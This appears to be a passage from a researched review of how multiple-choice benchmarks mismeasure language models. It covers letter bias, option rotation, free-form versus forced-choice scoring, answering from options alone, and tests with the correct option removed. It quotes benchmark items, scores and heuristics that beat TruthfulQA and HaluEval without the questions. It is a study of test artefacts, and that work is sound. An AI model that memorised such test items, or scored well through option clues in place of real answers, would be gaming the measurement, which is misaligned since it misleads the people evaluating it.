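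In an ordinary list, A is always first and D is always last, so a preference for a letter looks the same as a preference for a position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues ran one test with the letters shuffled, so that the first option might be labelled C, and another with no letters, in which the models chose an option's text. They measured bias by calculating accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points in the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of its bias was towards letters. Position bias was less regular, and for Llama 2 13B the imbalance grew from 7.5 to 9.6 points when the letters were removed.

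Removing the option letters lowered average accuracy on MMLU by 2.1 points, so it is not a good remedy. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to consider the options without bias didn't help, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the imbalance only from 5.5 to 4.5 points.

### Averaging over option orders

A more effective remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities for each option. Suppose a question has two options, "energy" (correct) and "matter", and a model with a preference for A gives these probabilities:

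| Order | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| A is "matter", B is "energy" | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| A is "energy", B is "matter" | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The model picks A in both orders, so it is wrong in the first and right in the second. The average for "energy" is (0.39 + 0.78)/2, or about 0.58, and the average for "matter" is about 0.42, so averaging gives the correct answer, "energy". Four options have 24 possible orders, but testers usually use only four, rotating the list so that each option appears once under each letter.

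Zheng and colleagues also developed a cheaper correction, called PriDe. It assumes that each observed probability is proportional to the product of two things:

P(letter) ∝ prior preference for the letter × belief in the option under that letter

In the example, each option appears once under each letter, so when a letter's probabilities in the two orders are multiplied, the model's beliefs about the options contribute the same factor to both letters. The products differ only because the model prefers one letter. The geometric mean is √(0.61 × 0.78) = 0.69 for A and √(0.39 × 0.22) = 0.29 for B. Rescaled to add up to one, these give a prior of about 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. Dividing the first row by this prior and rescaling again gives 0.40 for "matter" and 0.60 for "energy", so a tester who knows the prior needs only one order.

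PriDe estimates the model's prior for each letter by rotating the options on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and uses the average to correct the answers to the rest. This takes 1.15 times the computation of an ordinary test, while rotating the options on every question takes four times. Averaged over the 20 models on ARC, full rotation reduced the imbalance between letters by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7 points. PriDe reduced the imbalance by 5.6 points but raised accuracy by only 1.3. Full rotation probably raises accuracy more because averaging four readings also cancels errors unrelated to the letters.

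Both methods correct the probabilities of the option letters, which is of limited use if the model wasn't going to start its answer with one. *Look at the Text* found two models whose first-token and written answers disagreed on more than half of the MMLU questions. Their written answers were less biased than their first-token answers, even after the first-token answers were corrected with PriDe.

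### Sensitivity to labels in newer models

Rotating the options doesn't control for how they are formatted. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, studied multiple-choice questions about images. They rotated the options and varied only the formatting: four kinds of label (such as A or 1), four ways of punctuating it and three ways of separating the options. They tested the resulting 48 formats on seven models and five sets of questions. On one set, changing the format shifted the accuracy of the model LLaVA-OV by nearly 50 percentage points and moved it from second-lowest to first place.

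Much of this comes from how the software splits text into tokens. In some formats, "(A" becomes a single token, so the prompt doesn't contain the separate "A" token that the model is supposed to reply with. Average accuracy in such formats was 30.6 points lower for LLaVA-OV and 18.3 points lower for Qwen2-VL. The later Qwen2.5-VL was unaffected, and Gemma 3 always keeps the letter separate.

More recent and larger models varied less than LLaVA-OV. On one set of questions, the accuracy of GPT-5.2-mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% across formats, and that of the smaller GPT-5.2-nano from 57.2% to 61.4%. Mini scored higher than nano in all 48 formats, but Qwen2.5-VL's 7-billion-parameter version beat its 32-billion-parameter version in 7 of the 48. A format effect of about four points therefore matters mainly when two models are close in accuracy.

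### What standard methods can repair

Testers can fix many of these faults by rotating the options, reading the written answer for chat models, and checking how much probability the options have before rescaling. For base models, OLMES also specifies the prompt. It puts a space before each letter in the list, so that the letter has the same token there as in the answer, and includes five worked examples whose correct answers don't favour one letter. Guo and colleagues cite work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which the handling of that space alone changed accuracy by up to 11%.

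The OLMES standard allows letter choice for models that can handle it and cloze reading for those that can't. It makes scores reproducible, but when one model is scored by letter and another by cloze reading, some of the difference between their scores may come from the method.

Testers also can't rely on a standard to decide what a test should measure. On the 895 moral questions that Llama 2 7B refused to answer, first-token reading gives the model a score, which is relevant to what it could answer, while text reading gives it zero, which is relevant to what a user would get. Averaging over option orders produces one answer per question whether the model chose the same option every time or changed its choice with each rotation, so testers who want to know how stable the choices are have to report that separately.

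Rotating the options also does not make a forced choice equivalent to a free-form answer. Rosenthal and colleagues also ranked their seven models on free-form answers to the same visual questions. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, to compare these rankings with the forced-choice rankings. Tau was 0.67 on one set of questions, 0.52 on another and only 0.09 on a third. These figures are rough because they cover only seven models, and the model that graded the free-form answers came from the same family as some of those it graded.

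## The same questions asked with and without answer options

Besides Rosenthal and colleagues, several groups of researchers have asked language models the same questions with and without answer options. Their results bear on three claims: that scores fall without options, that models get some questions right in only one format, and that the ranking of models changes. Evidence for one claim isn't always evidence for another. If every model lost 15 points without options, the ranking would stay the same. A model can also get the same score in both formats but answer different questions correctly.

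### Generating an answer and picking one

Chandak and colleagues describe the difference formally. In a free-form test, a model receives a question Q and writes a reply R, and the tester has to decide whether R belongs to A, the set of all correct replies to Q. This can be difficult because A usually contains many wordings of the same answer and sometimes several different answers. In a multiple-choice test, the model also receives one member of A and several wrong answers, and the tester only checks whether the model picked the member of A. This makes grading trivial, but the model has to tell a correct answer from a few incorrect ones instead of producing a correct answer.

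To compare the difficulty of answering multiple-choice questions, verifying answers and generating them, Chandak and colleagues imagine a perfect solver for each task and work out which of the others it could do. A solver that can verify any proposed answer could pass every multiple-choice test by checking the options one at a time. But a solver that can only pick the right option relies on a guarantee that one of them is right, so it can't judge a single proposed answer. If a question has only one correct answer, a solver that can generate it can also verify proposals by comparing them with its own answer. A solver that can only verify would have to generate the answer by checking possible answers one after another, which could take a very long time.

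When a question has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than checking a proposed one. Anyone can draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but nobody knows an efficient general method for checking whether two networks have the same structure.

Alibaba's Qwen models showed an order of difficulty similar to a perfect solver's on MMLU-Pro and on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They were much better at picking the right option than at generating the answer. When they had to verify every option separately, they were about as accurate as when they generated the answer.

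### Clues in the options

Chandak and colleagues measured how well a model can pick the right answer without seeing the question. They trained Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, on lists of options alone and tested it on lists it had not seen.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Option-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
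| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Some of these benchmarks are repaired versions of older ones. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its second version has only two options per question because picking the odd one out of four often gave the right answer. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag meant to exclude questions with such flaws, yet the trained model did even better on it.

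The clues that let a model pick the correct option without seeing the question can be simple. In one biology question from MMLU-Pro, the correct option is much longer than the other nine and lists more parts of a cell. In a question about the entropy of a gas, nine options are values in J/K and the correct one is "0" with no unit. Options written by language models seem to make such guessing easier. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten with the help of GPT-4 Turbo, and accuracy when models saw only the options rose slightly, even though the chance level fell from 25% to 10%.

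These figures show how much information the options contain for a model trained to find it, but not how often an ordinary model uses that information when it can also see the question. Without that training, Qwen3-4B answered 23% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly from the options alone. For benchmarks without separate training data, Chandak and colleagues also trained the model on half of the test questions, so it could learn patterns specific to that benchmark.

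Options can also help a model that tries to solve the problem. The entropy question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The gas gains about 2.9 J/K and its surroundings lose the same amount, so the total is zero. Without options, Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 J/K. None of the ten options has this value, so the list would have shown the model that its answer was wrong.

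Chandak and colleagues found that models typically begin a multiple-choice question by solving it as if it had no options. If their answer isn't on the list, they try again or go through the options one by one. Raman and colleagues tested separately how much models gain from being able to reason after seeing the options.

### Grading the free-form answers

Comparing the two formats reliably requires accurate grading of the free-text answers. Exact string matching rejects correct paraphrases, and older measures that count shared word sequences agree only weakly with human graders. In 2024, Li and colleagues published a rule-based method that takes little compute to decide whether two answers are equivalent, and Myrzakhan and colleagues converted multiple-choice benchmarks into open questions for a leaderboard. Balepur and colleagues, citing the leaderboard, note that it is difficult to find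 questions that make sense without their options and to score the replies.

Chandak and colleagues first tested answer matching on the hardest level of MATH, where answers are numbers or expressions and a program can check replies with fixed rules. They graded Qwen2.5-7B's replies in several ways and compared each method's grades with the program's.

Simple agreement would be a misleading measure here. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that marks everything correct will agree with the truth 70% of the time. Scott's π corrects for this:

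π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if both graders gave the mark "correct" at the same rate m, which is the average of their two actual rates:

Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)²

For the grader that marks everything correct, m is the average of 0.70 and 1.00, or 0.85. Pₑ is therefore 0.745, and π is (0.70 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about −0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Chandak and colleagues prefer π to Cohen's kappa because, for the same observed agreement, kappa is higher when the two graders' rates of marking answers correct are further apart.

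| Method | What the tested model sees | π |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze reading | The question | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | The question and all the options | 0.26 |
| Verifying each option | The question and one option at a time | 0.43 |
| Judge model without a reference answer (DeepSeek V3) | The question | 0.72 |
| Answer matching (Qwen3 1.7B) | The question | 0.97 |
| Answer matching (DeepSeek V3) | The question | 0.98 |

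Giving DeepSeek V3 the reference answer raised its grading score in the table from 0.72 to 0.98. With that answer, even a model with 1.7 billion parameters graded almost perfectly. Cloze reading did worst, possibly because the model can't reason before the tester reads off the probabilities.

In the verification test, the model got credit only if it accepted the correct option and rejected all the others. Its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often gave different results for which questions it could answer (π was only 0.43).

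The comparison favours answer matching in one respect, because the matcher grades the same reply as the program, whereas the multiple-choice result comes from a separate attempt. A model that answers the same open question twice won't always get the same result, so the agreement between two free-form attempts would be a better upper limit on how closely multiple choice could match the program. However, variation between attempts can explain at most about 30% of the disagreements between multiple choice and the program. It should produce disagreements in both directions about equally often, but in 85% of them the model was right only with the options.

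Free-form answers need human graders. For MMLU-Pro, Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 rate how well each question would work without its options, then sampled 800 of the best-rated questions across subjects. They gave 200 each to GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. Each model also answered all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Two of the researchers independently compared the replies with the reference answers, using web searches and calculators. They also rated whether each question was specific enough and had only one correct answer, and kept 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond.

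On these questions, Qwen3-4B agreed with a human grader nearly as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and larger models from DeepSeek and Meta were within the human range. Judge models without a reference answer did worse. Over 80% of the errors that DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made when judging without one came from accepting wrong answers.

The human graders and the matching model both compared a reply with a reference. Their agreement shows that the model can do this comparison, but not that the references are correct. Many of the questions require expert knowledge, so the graders couldn't have checked the references for those.

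### How far scores fall

Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy on the 126 GPQA Diamond questions fell by over 20% without options, to 60% for the best models. Lucky guesses can't explain the whole drop, because they would raise a score of 60% only to 70%, and a score that fell by more than 20% to reach 60% must have started above 75%.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran a similar test with more recent models. Eighteen models answered GPQA Diamond questions without options, and a panel of five language models graded the replies against the reference answers by majority vote. No model graded its own replies. Chen then compared scores with and without options on the same questions for the 11 models that had also taken the multiple-choice version. The middle column below shows Chen's figures after the correction for guessing.

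| 11 models | With options | With options, corrected for guessing | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 66% | 55% | 51% |
| Best model's accuracy | 91% | 88% | 77% |

If the know-or-guess assumption is roughly right, guessing explains about 11 of the 15 points the average model lost, but only 3 of the 14 the best model lost. Unclear questions may explain some of the rest. Chen doesn't describe a filter for questions that depend on their options. Chandak and colleagues' graders rejected 72 of the 198 questions in this benchmark, and at that rate almost 30 of Chen's 79 fully graded questions would be unsuitable. A strong model would lose the most on such questions, because it answers more of them correctly when it can see what kind of answer the question writer wanted.

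Chen was mainly interested in questions that every model gets wrong, because no vote among the models can give the right answer to those. Without answer options, all 18 models failed 10 of the 79 questions (13%, 95% interval 6% to 22%). That count rises to 19 if all the judges must accept a reply for it to be graded correct, and falls to 3 if one judge is enough.

With options, Chen found no question that every model missed among 130 that 52 models had answered. This is limited evidence that at least one model knew each answer, because if 52 models guessed independently on a four-option question, the chance that all of them would miss it is less than one in a million. A pool of that size will almost always include a model that picks the right letter, even if none could have produced the answer. The free-form result is better evidence of shared ignorance, although some of the ten questions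 may be unclear without their options. Chen also excluded 51 questions because at least one model's answer was missing. Those questions were harder on average, so the true share that every model would miss may be higher.

### Different verdicts on the same question

The low agreement on MATH came from a single small model. *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for five commercial models from Google and Alibaba. The benchmark has 1,080 questions about recordings that last from ten minutes to over two hours, and each question has a four-option and an open-ended version. Language models grade the open-ended answers against criteria written for each question, and some criteria require the answer to say when something happens in the recording.

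Huang and colleagues counted an open answer as passing if it earned at least 80% of the credit and as failing if it earned at most 20%. About 39% of the answers fell in between. The others divide as follows, as shares of all pairs of a model and a question:

| | Open answer passes | Open answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right option | 21% | 19% |
| Picked a wrong option | 6% | 15% |

The results with and without options matched in 36 of the 61 percentage points that the table covers. Where they differed, models were about three times as likely to be right only with options as right only without them. Guessing explains part of this, but random guesses on the questions that models got wrong without options would have been right about a quarter of the time. The models picked the right option in 19 of those 34 percentage points, or 56% of the time.

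In 6% of cases, the model passed the open question but failed the forced choice. These make up more than a fifth of the cases in which the open answer passed, so a forced choice can also miss knowledge that a model shows when it writes freely. In one example, all five models correctly answered an open question about the content of a recording, but four of them chose a more dramatic distractor when given the options.

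The gap between the two formats depends on the type of question. When asked when the first customer testimonial in a recording begins, all five models picked 08:12 from four options. Without options, their answers ranged from 01:14 to 08:44, and none was within the five seconds that the graders allowed. Two models quoted the testimonial's opening words correctly but still gave the wrong time. Across all the questions about when something happens, the open-ended score was 53% of the multiple-choice accuracy. On counting questions, the models did badly in both formats, and the open-ended score was only slightly lower. When asked about the acoustics of a recording, all five models picked "dry close-mic studio" and described the same setting without options.

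These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of the options. Open answers in this benchmark must include supporting details, unlike multiple-choice answers. A model that gives the correct main answer can therefore score below 80% because it left out some of those details.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested more directly whether models can recognise better answers than they produce. Their benchmark asks models to write as someone in a particular setting between 1831 and 1930 might have, such as an Indian historian in 1922, and takes its reference answers from texts of the period. The researchers showed each model its own answers that had scored below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, each next to the reference answer. The reasoning models rejected their own answer in 71% to 84% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random.

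A multiple-choice test would therefore overstate what the models can write for this kind of question, and Underwood and colleagues decided not to use one. They note that earlier research found that language models were better at generating than at understanding, and suggest that reasoning may have changed this. Their task could also be unusual, since it may be much easier to criticise an imitation of Victorian prose than to write a good one. The models may have recognised the authentic text by its style without knowing whether its content was right for the setting.

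### Changes in rankings

Removing the answer options can also change how models rank, which matters to someone choosing between them. Chandak and colleagues compared the rankings of 17 models on the filtered questions and found several changes. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 fell considerably in the ranking without options. On GPQA Diamond, Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell furthest. Small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune these models for conversation, which would help them with free-form answers, but they didn't test this explanation.

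With 126 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so small changes in rank on GPQA Diamond mean little. Chandak and colleagues mark which changes are statistically significant. They graded the answers with three different matching models and the rankings did not differ significantly, so the choice of matcher doesn't seem to explain the changes. They also found no signs that a matcher favours its own replies.

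In *LongAudioSpan*, the formats agree about large differences and disagree about small ones. All five commercial models scored higher than every open model on average, both with and without options. The order among the five changed:

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-ended score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 74.6% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 68.1% | 42.4% |
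| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.3% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 41.3% |

When the answer options are removed, Gemini 3 Flash moves from fourth place to first among the five models, and the other four keep their order. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was the only one of the five whose ability to place events in time didn't decline in longer recordings. The grading criteria for the open answers give credit for placing events in time, so the change in ranking reflects those criteria as well as the missing options.

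The largest reversal comes from *Chronologic*, which scores its fill-in-the-blank questions in two ways. The first resembles cloze reading and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the authentic answer and several distractors. On this measure, the instruction-tuned version of Talkie 1930, a model trained only on text from before 1931, scored 37.4% and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 8.6%. The second requires the model to write the missing text, and on this measure Talkie scored 6.3% and Qwen 7.3%. Models trained on modern text tend to assign higher probability to modern wording, which can push them below chance on the first measure. Talkie's tendency to favor period wording helps it there, but it has trouble following the instructions. Underwood and colleagues conclude that the first score is suited to research on how probable a statement was in a given period, and the second to conversation.

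### The dispute over the format

Balepur and colleagues argue that free-form questions should have a larger role because they are closer to what people ask of language models. They estimate that only 7.2% of requests in the ChatGPT conversations they examined asked the model to evaluate or compare something. Most of the others asked for text, code or explanations. They add that picking and generating answers are separate skills in which models can be inconsistent, and that it is hard to write multiple-choice questions that test the ability to analyze or create something new. The usage figures alone don't justify a larger role for free-form questions, since an unnatural test can still predict performance on natural tasks. The changed rankings are better evidence against multiple-choice questions because they show that this prediction sometimes fails.

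*Multiple-Choice Questions Are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators* (Zhang et al., 2024) takes the opposite position, and is also the source of the multiple-choice version of MATH that Chandak and colleagues used. The efficiency argument is weak when models can reason before answering, because comparing a reply with a reference answer adds little to the cost of generating the reply. With Llama 4 Scout as the matcher, free-form testing could even be cheaper than multiple choice.

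The evidence that multiple choice is robust is mixed. With a fixed answer key, the same letter is always marked the same way, and Chandak and colleagues accept that multiple choice reliably measures how well a model does on multiple-choice tests. But the letter a model picks can change with the order and formatting of the options. The π of 0.26 on MATH shows that multiple choice is a poor guide to which problems a model can solve without options. That figure comes from one model, so it doesn't show whether multiple choice would rank several models correctly.

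Defenders of multiple choice can object that free-form testing works only for some questions. Chandak and colleagues' first filter cut MMLU-Pro from about 12,000 questions to 5,500, and the human graders then rejected 38% of their sample. If the sample is representative, little more than a quarter of the benchmark is suitable. GPQA Diamond lost 36% of its questions. Filtering also changes the mix of subjects. Questions with numerical answers tend to pass, while the shares of law, psychology and history shrink, so a free-form score on the filtered set depends more on science and mathematics than a score on the original benchmark did.

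This objection limits how widely the results apply, but it doesn't explain the changed rankings, because Chandak and colleagues compared the two formats on the same filtered questions. They also ranked the models on the unfiltered sets and found larger changes on MMLU-Pro, where Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped considerably. They argue that unclear questions only add noise, which matters little for a ranking. They may be underestimating the effect, since some models could be better than others at guessing what kind of answer is expected when a question is unclear.

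Testers can avoid some of the loss by rewriting questions or listing several acceptable answers. *Chronologic* has more than one authentic answer for 10% of its questions and uses them to estimate how much a good answer may vary. Answer matching is still unsuitable for tasks such as translation, summaries and proofs, where good answers differ too much for a short reference to cover them. For these tasks, graders need detailed criteria, as in *LongAudioSpan*, or several examples to compare answers with, as in *Chronologic*. Language models make these harder judgments in both benchmarks.

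A matching model may also mark vague replies or lists of several candidates as correct. Chandak and colleagues asked reasoning models to put one final answer between markers and graded only that part, which makes long lists of candidates easier to exclude. Their validation covers ordinary replies, but the risk would be greatest if developers optimised their models to score well with a known matcher.

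Balepur and colleagues would also keep multiple choice for testing reading comprehension, checking objective facts, and evaluating models that will have to compare answers, such as those that grade other models or sort search results. They propose a format in which the model picks an option and justifies its choice in writing. In their example, a model picks "fuel" for the question about heat, light and sound, then explains that all three are forms of energy. A test that recorded only the letter would mark this wrong, but a grader who read the justification could see that the model knew the answer and give it partial credit.

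## Tests that hide the question or remove the correct answer

A model that picks the right option may have worked out the answer, or it may have relied on clues in the list. Researchers use two tests to tell which. In one, the model sees the options but not the question, so a score above chance shows that the options alone contain clues to the answer. In the other, the model sees the question but the correct option has been removed, so a model that knows the answer should reject every option.

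### Answering without the question

Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick answers from the options alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, had already found that models without such training can do this with only 5 to 25 worked examples in the prompt. They tested four open models on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the model did significantly better than always picking the most common answer letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag.

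Balepur and colleagues tested three possible explanations:

- **Memorisation.** The models might have seen the test during training. To check this, the researchers showed the question but made all four options identical, left them blank or omitted them, so only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and barely. This makes exact memorisation unlikely, but a model that remembered the answer's wording and not its letter would also have failed this check.
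- **Cues in the options.** The models judged each option separately as true or false. If a model accepted two options and one was correct, it got half a point, as if it had guessed between them. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so they were probably comparing options as well as judging each one. On HellaSwag, two of the three models compared did better with one option at a time.
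- **Guessing the hidden question.** The models wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as answering from the options directly. The researchers examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 had written an answerable question and picked the correct option. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the original.

Newer models can answer from the options alone without worked examples. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 of them this way, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers also read 180 explanations that three models wrote while answering ARC questions. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the question.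 The reconstructed questions matched the original 83% of the time when the model picked the correct option, and 9% of the time when it picked a wrong one.

Accuracy on the options alone therefore partly reflects knowledge that the test is meant to measure. The researchers acknowledge that the models' explanations are weak evidence of how they chose, because a model's written reasoning may not be what determined its answer.

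Question writers can also find flaws by reading the model's explanations. One question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and correctly picked the engine, explaining that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

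### Simple rules that beat TruthfulQA

A few rules can be enough to pass a poorly constructed test, as Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed with Mark Kurzeja in *Gaming TruthfulQA*. Each question in the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has one correct option and several false ones, many of which paraphrase each other. One rule is to eliminate options that mean the same thing, such as two saying that "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about smoking weed and about smoking marijuana, because only one option can be correct. A second rule, picking the odd one out, gave the right answer to 73% of the 256 questions Turner examined, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. Combining the two rules would in theory give 79.6%, though Turner later said this might be a slight overestimate. A language model that applied the rules without seeing the questions scored about 67%.

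Kurzeja found a flaw in HaluEval, a test in which a model judges whether an answer contains invented information. On the question-answering part, a rule that labels an answer as invented if it is longer than 27 characters was right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%.

TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that has only one true and one false option per question. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) argue that past scores are probably still valid. If models had been exploiting the extra options, capable ones should have done better on the old version, but nearly all of them did better on the new one. This is weak evidence, because cutting the options to two also raises the chance level from about 20% to 50%. Evans and colleagues also found that models performed very similarly on the two versions, but they still recommend the new one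 in case future models exploit the flaw. Chandak and colleagues showed with their trained model that the new version also contains clues.

### Filtering a legal exam against one model

An obvious fix is to delete every question that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, in eight random orders, and it picked the right one 38.3% of the time. It was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Ovcharov removed the questions that Haiku got right at least five times, which left 8,128.

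On these, Haiku's option-only accuracy was 20.4%, below chance. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, still scored 51.5%.

Position bias can inflate such scores, so Ovcharov calculated the score each model would get from its letter preferences alone. The calculation is to multiply how often the model picks each letter by how often that letter is correct, then add the four products. Llama 3.1 8B picks A 92% of the time, and A is correct for 29% of the questions, so A alone contributes about 27 percentage points. The other letters bring the total to 28.7%, almost the model's entire score.

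| Model | Option-only accuracy | Expected from letter preference | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used for filtering) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

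In another check, which did not require estimating the preference, Ovcharov placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores the content of the options picks each position at a fixed rate, and the four rates add up to 100%, so its average accuracy over the four placements must be 25%. On 400 of the filtered questions, GPT-5.6 averaged 50% and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 36%.

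The filter did find clues. On a sample of the deleted questions, 11 of the 12 other models tested scored between 52% and 79% from the options alone. But the filter only removes questions that Haiku can answer this way, and a model with more legal knowledge can recognise other correct options. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor has "various" instead of "minor". Someone who knows the wording of Ukraine's civil code could tell them apart without reading the question.

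The exam and its answers have been public since July 2024, so the stronger models might also have memorised them. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it word for word, which they could not do from knowledge of the law because the examiner had made it up. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, but neither was more accurate on those questions when shown only the options. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, although Ovcharov had no equally strong model trained before the exam was published to compare them with.

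Reasoning doesn't seem to explain the differences between models either, since DeepSeek's R1 wrote an average of 1,363 tokens per item and still scored at chance when the question was hidden. When Sonnet 4.6 reasoned step by step, its accuracy on the 400 questions rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with the question and from 34.3% to 38.8% without it. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but the two are similar in size, so this doesn't show that reasoning is useless without the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger also found mixed results across 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of them with the question and in 15 without it.

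When Ovcharov replaced the distractors with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy when shown only the options fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. The options still contained clues, because a score that far below chance means a test-taker could gain by avoiding the options that look right.

The format of the options matters more. The four-option questions in LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, have options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on these when given only the options. For exams whose options make sense without the question, Ovcharov recommends reporting option-only accuracy, corrected for letter preference, alongside the ordinary score. Testers who filter questions should use several models from different companies.

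### Whether models ignore questions they can see

High accuracy from the options alone doesn't show that a model ignores the question when the question is included. A student who could guess the answer from the options might still read the question and work it out.

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) used 820 questions in pairs to test whether models owe their high rank on ordinary tests to clues in the options. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers. A model that looks only at the options will pick the same one both times, so it can't score above 50%. A model that owes its high rank to such clues should therefore rank lower on these pairs.

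None of the 12 models fell much. Kendall's tau between the ordinary ranking and the ranking on the pairs was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that such clues were not the main reason for the models' ranks.

This is good evidence about the ranking but not about the scores. If every model gained equally from clues in the options, all would lose accuracy on the pairs and keep their ranks. The test also covered only open models and common-sense questions. Balepur and colleagues later found that on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, a few models did almost as well without the question as with it when they answered without reasoning. Those models may have got much of their ordinary score from the options. Reasoning widened the gap between scores with and without the question, which suggests it helped them use the question.

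GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of Ovcharov's filtered questions when it could read them, and 51.5% on the full filtered set when it saw only the options. The gap roughly shows how much the question matters. At least 40 points of the model's score depend on the question, and the other 50 or so may come from the options, knowledge of the law, or both.

### Removing the correct option

A test can also check whether a model can recognize that every option is wrong. The usual way is to add "none of the above", which Raman and colleagues also did in some of their runs. A model should choose this option if it has worked out the answer and the answer isn't listed, and "I don't know" if it can't work out the answer. But including "none of the above" signals that the correct answer may be missing, and gives the model a letter it can pick by guessing.

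Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, left it out. They asked questions such as "What is 0 + 0?" with only the options 1 and 4, and told the model to reply solely with A or B. A model passed if it said that neither was right or gave the correct answer anyway. In one version, the prompt warned that the answer might not be in the list. In another, it told the model to pick an option even if both were wrong. These are the pass rates of some of the models on simple addition:

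| Model | With a warning | No extra instruction | Told to pick regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B, base model | 100% | 99% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B, trained on human preferences | 53% | 16% | 16% |

When the right answer was one of the two options, all five models picked it at least 89% of the time, so they could do the sums. Góral and colleagues argue that training models to be helpful can weaken what they call reflective judgment, the ability to override an instruction that leads to an error. The evidence for this is mixed, since one DeepSeek model passed every time after training on human preferences, and a base model may pass partly because it is worse at following instructions. The prompt's wording also affects the results. Without a warning, Llama's pass rate averaged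 80% over six prompts, about twice its rate with the original prompt.

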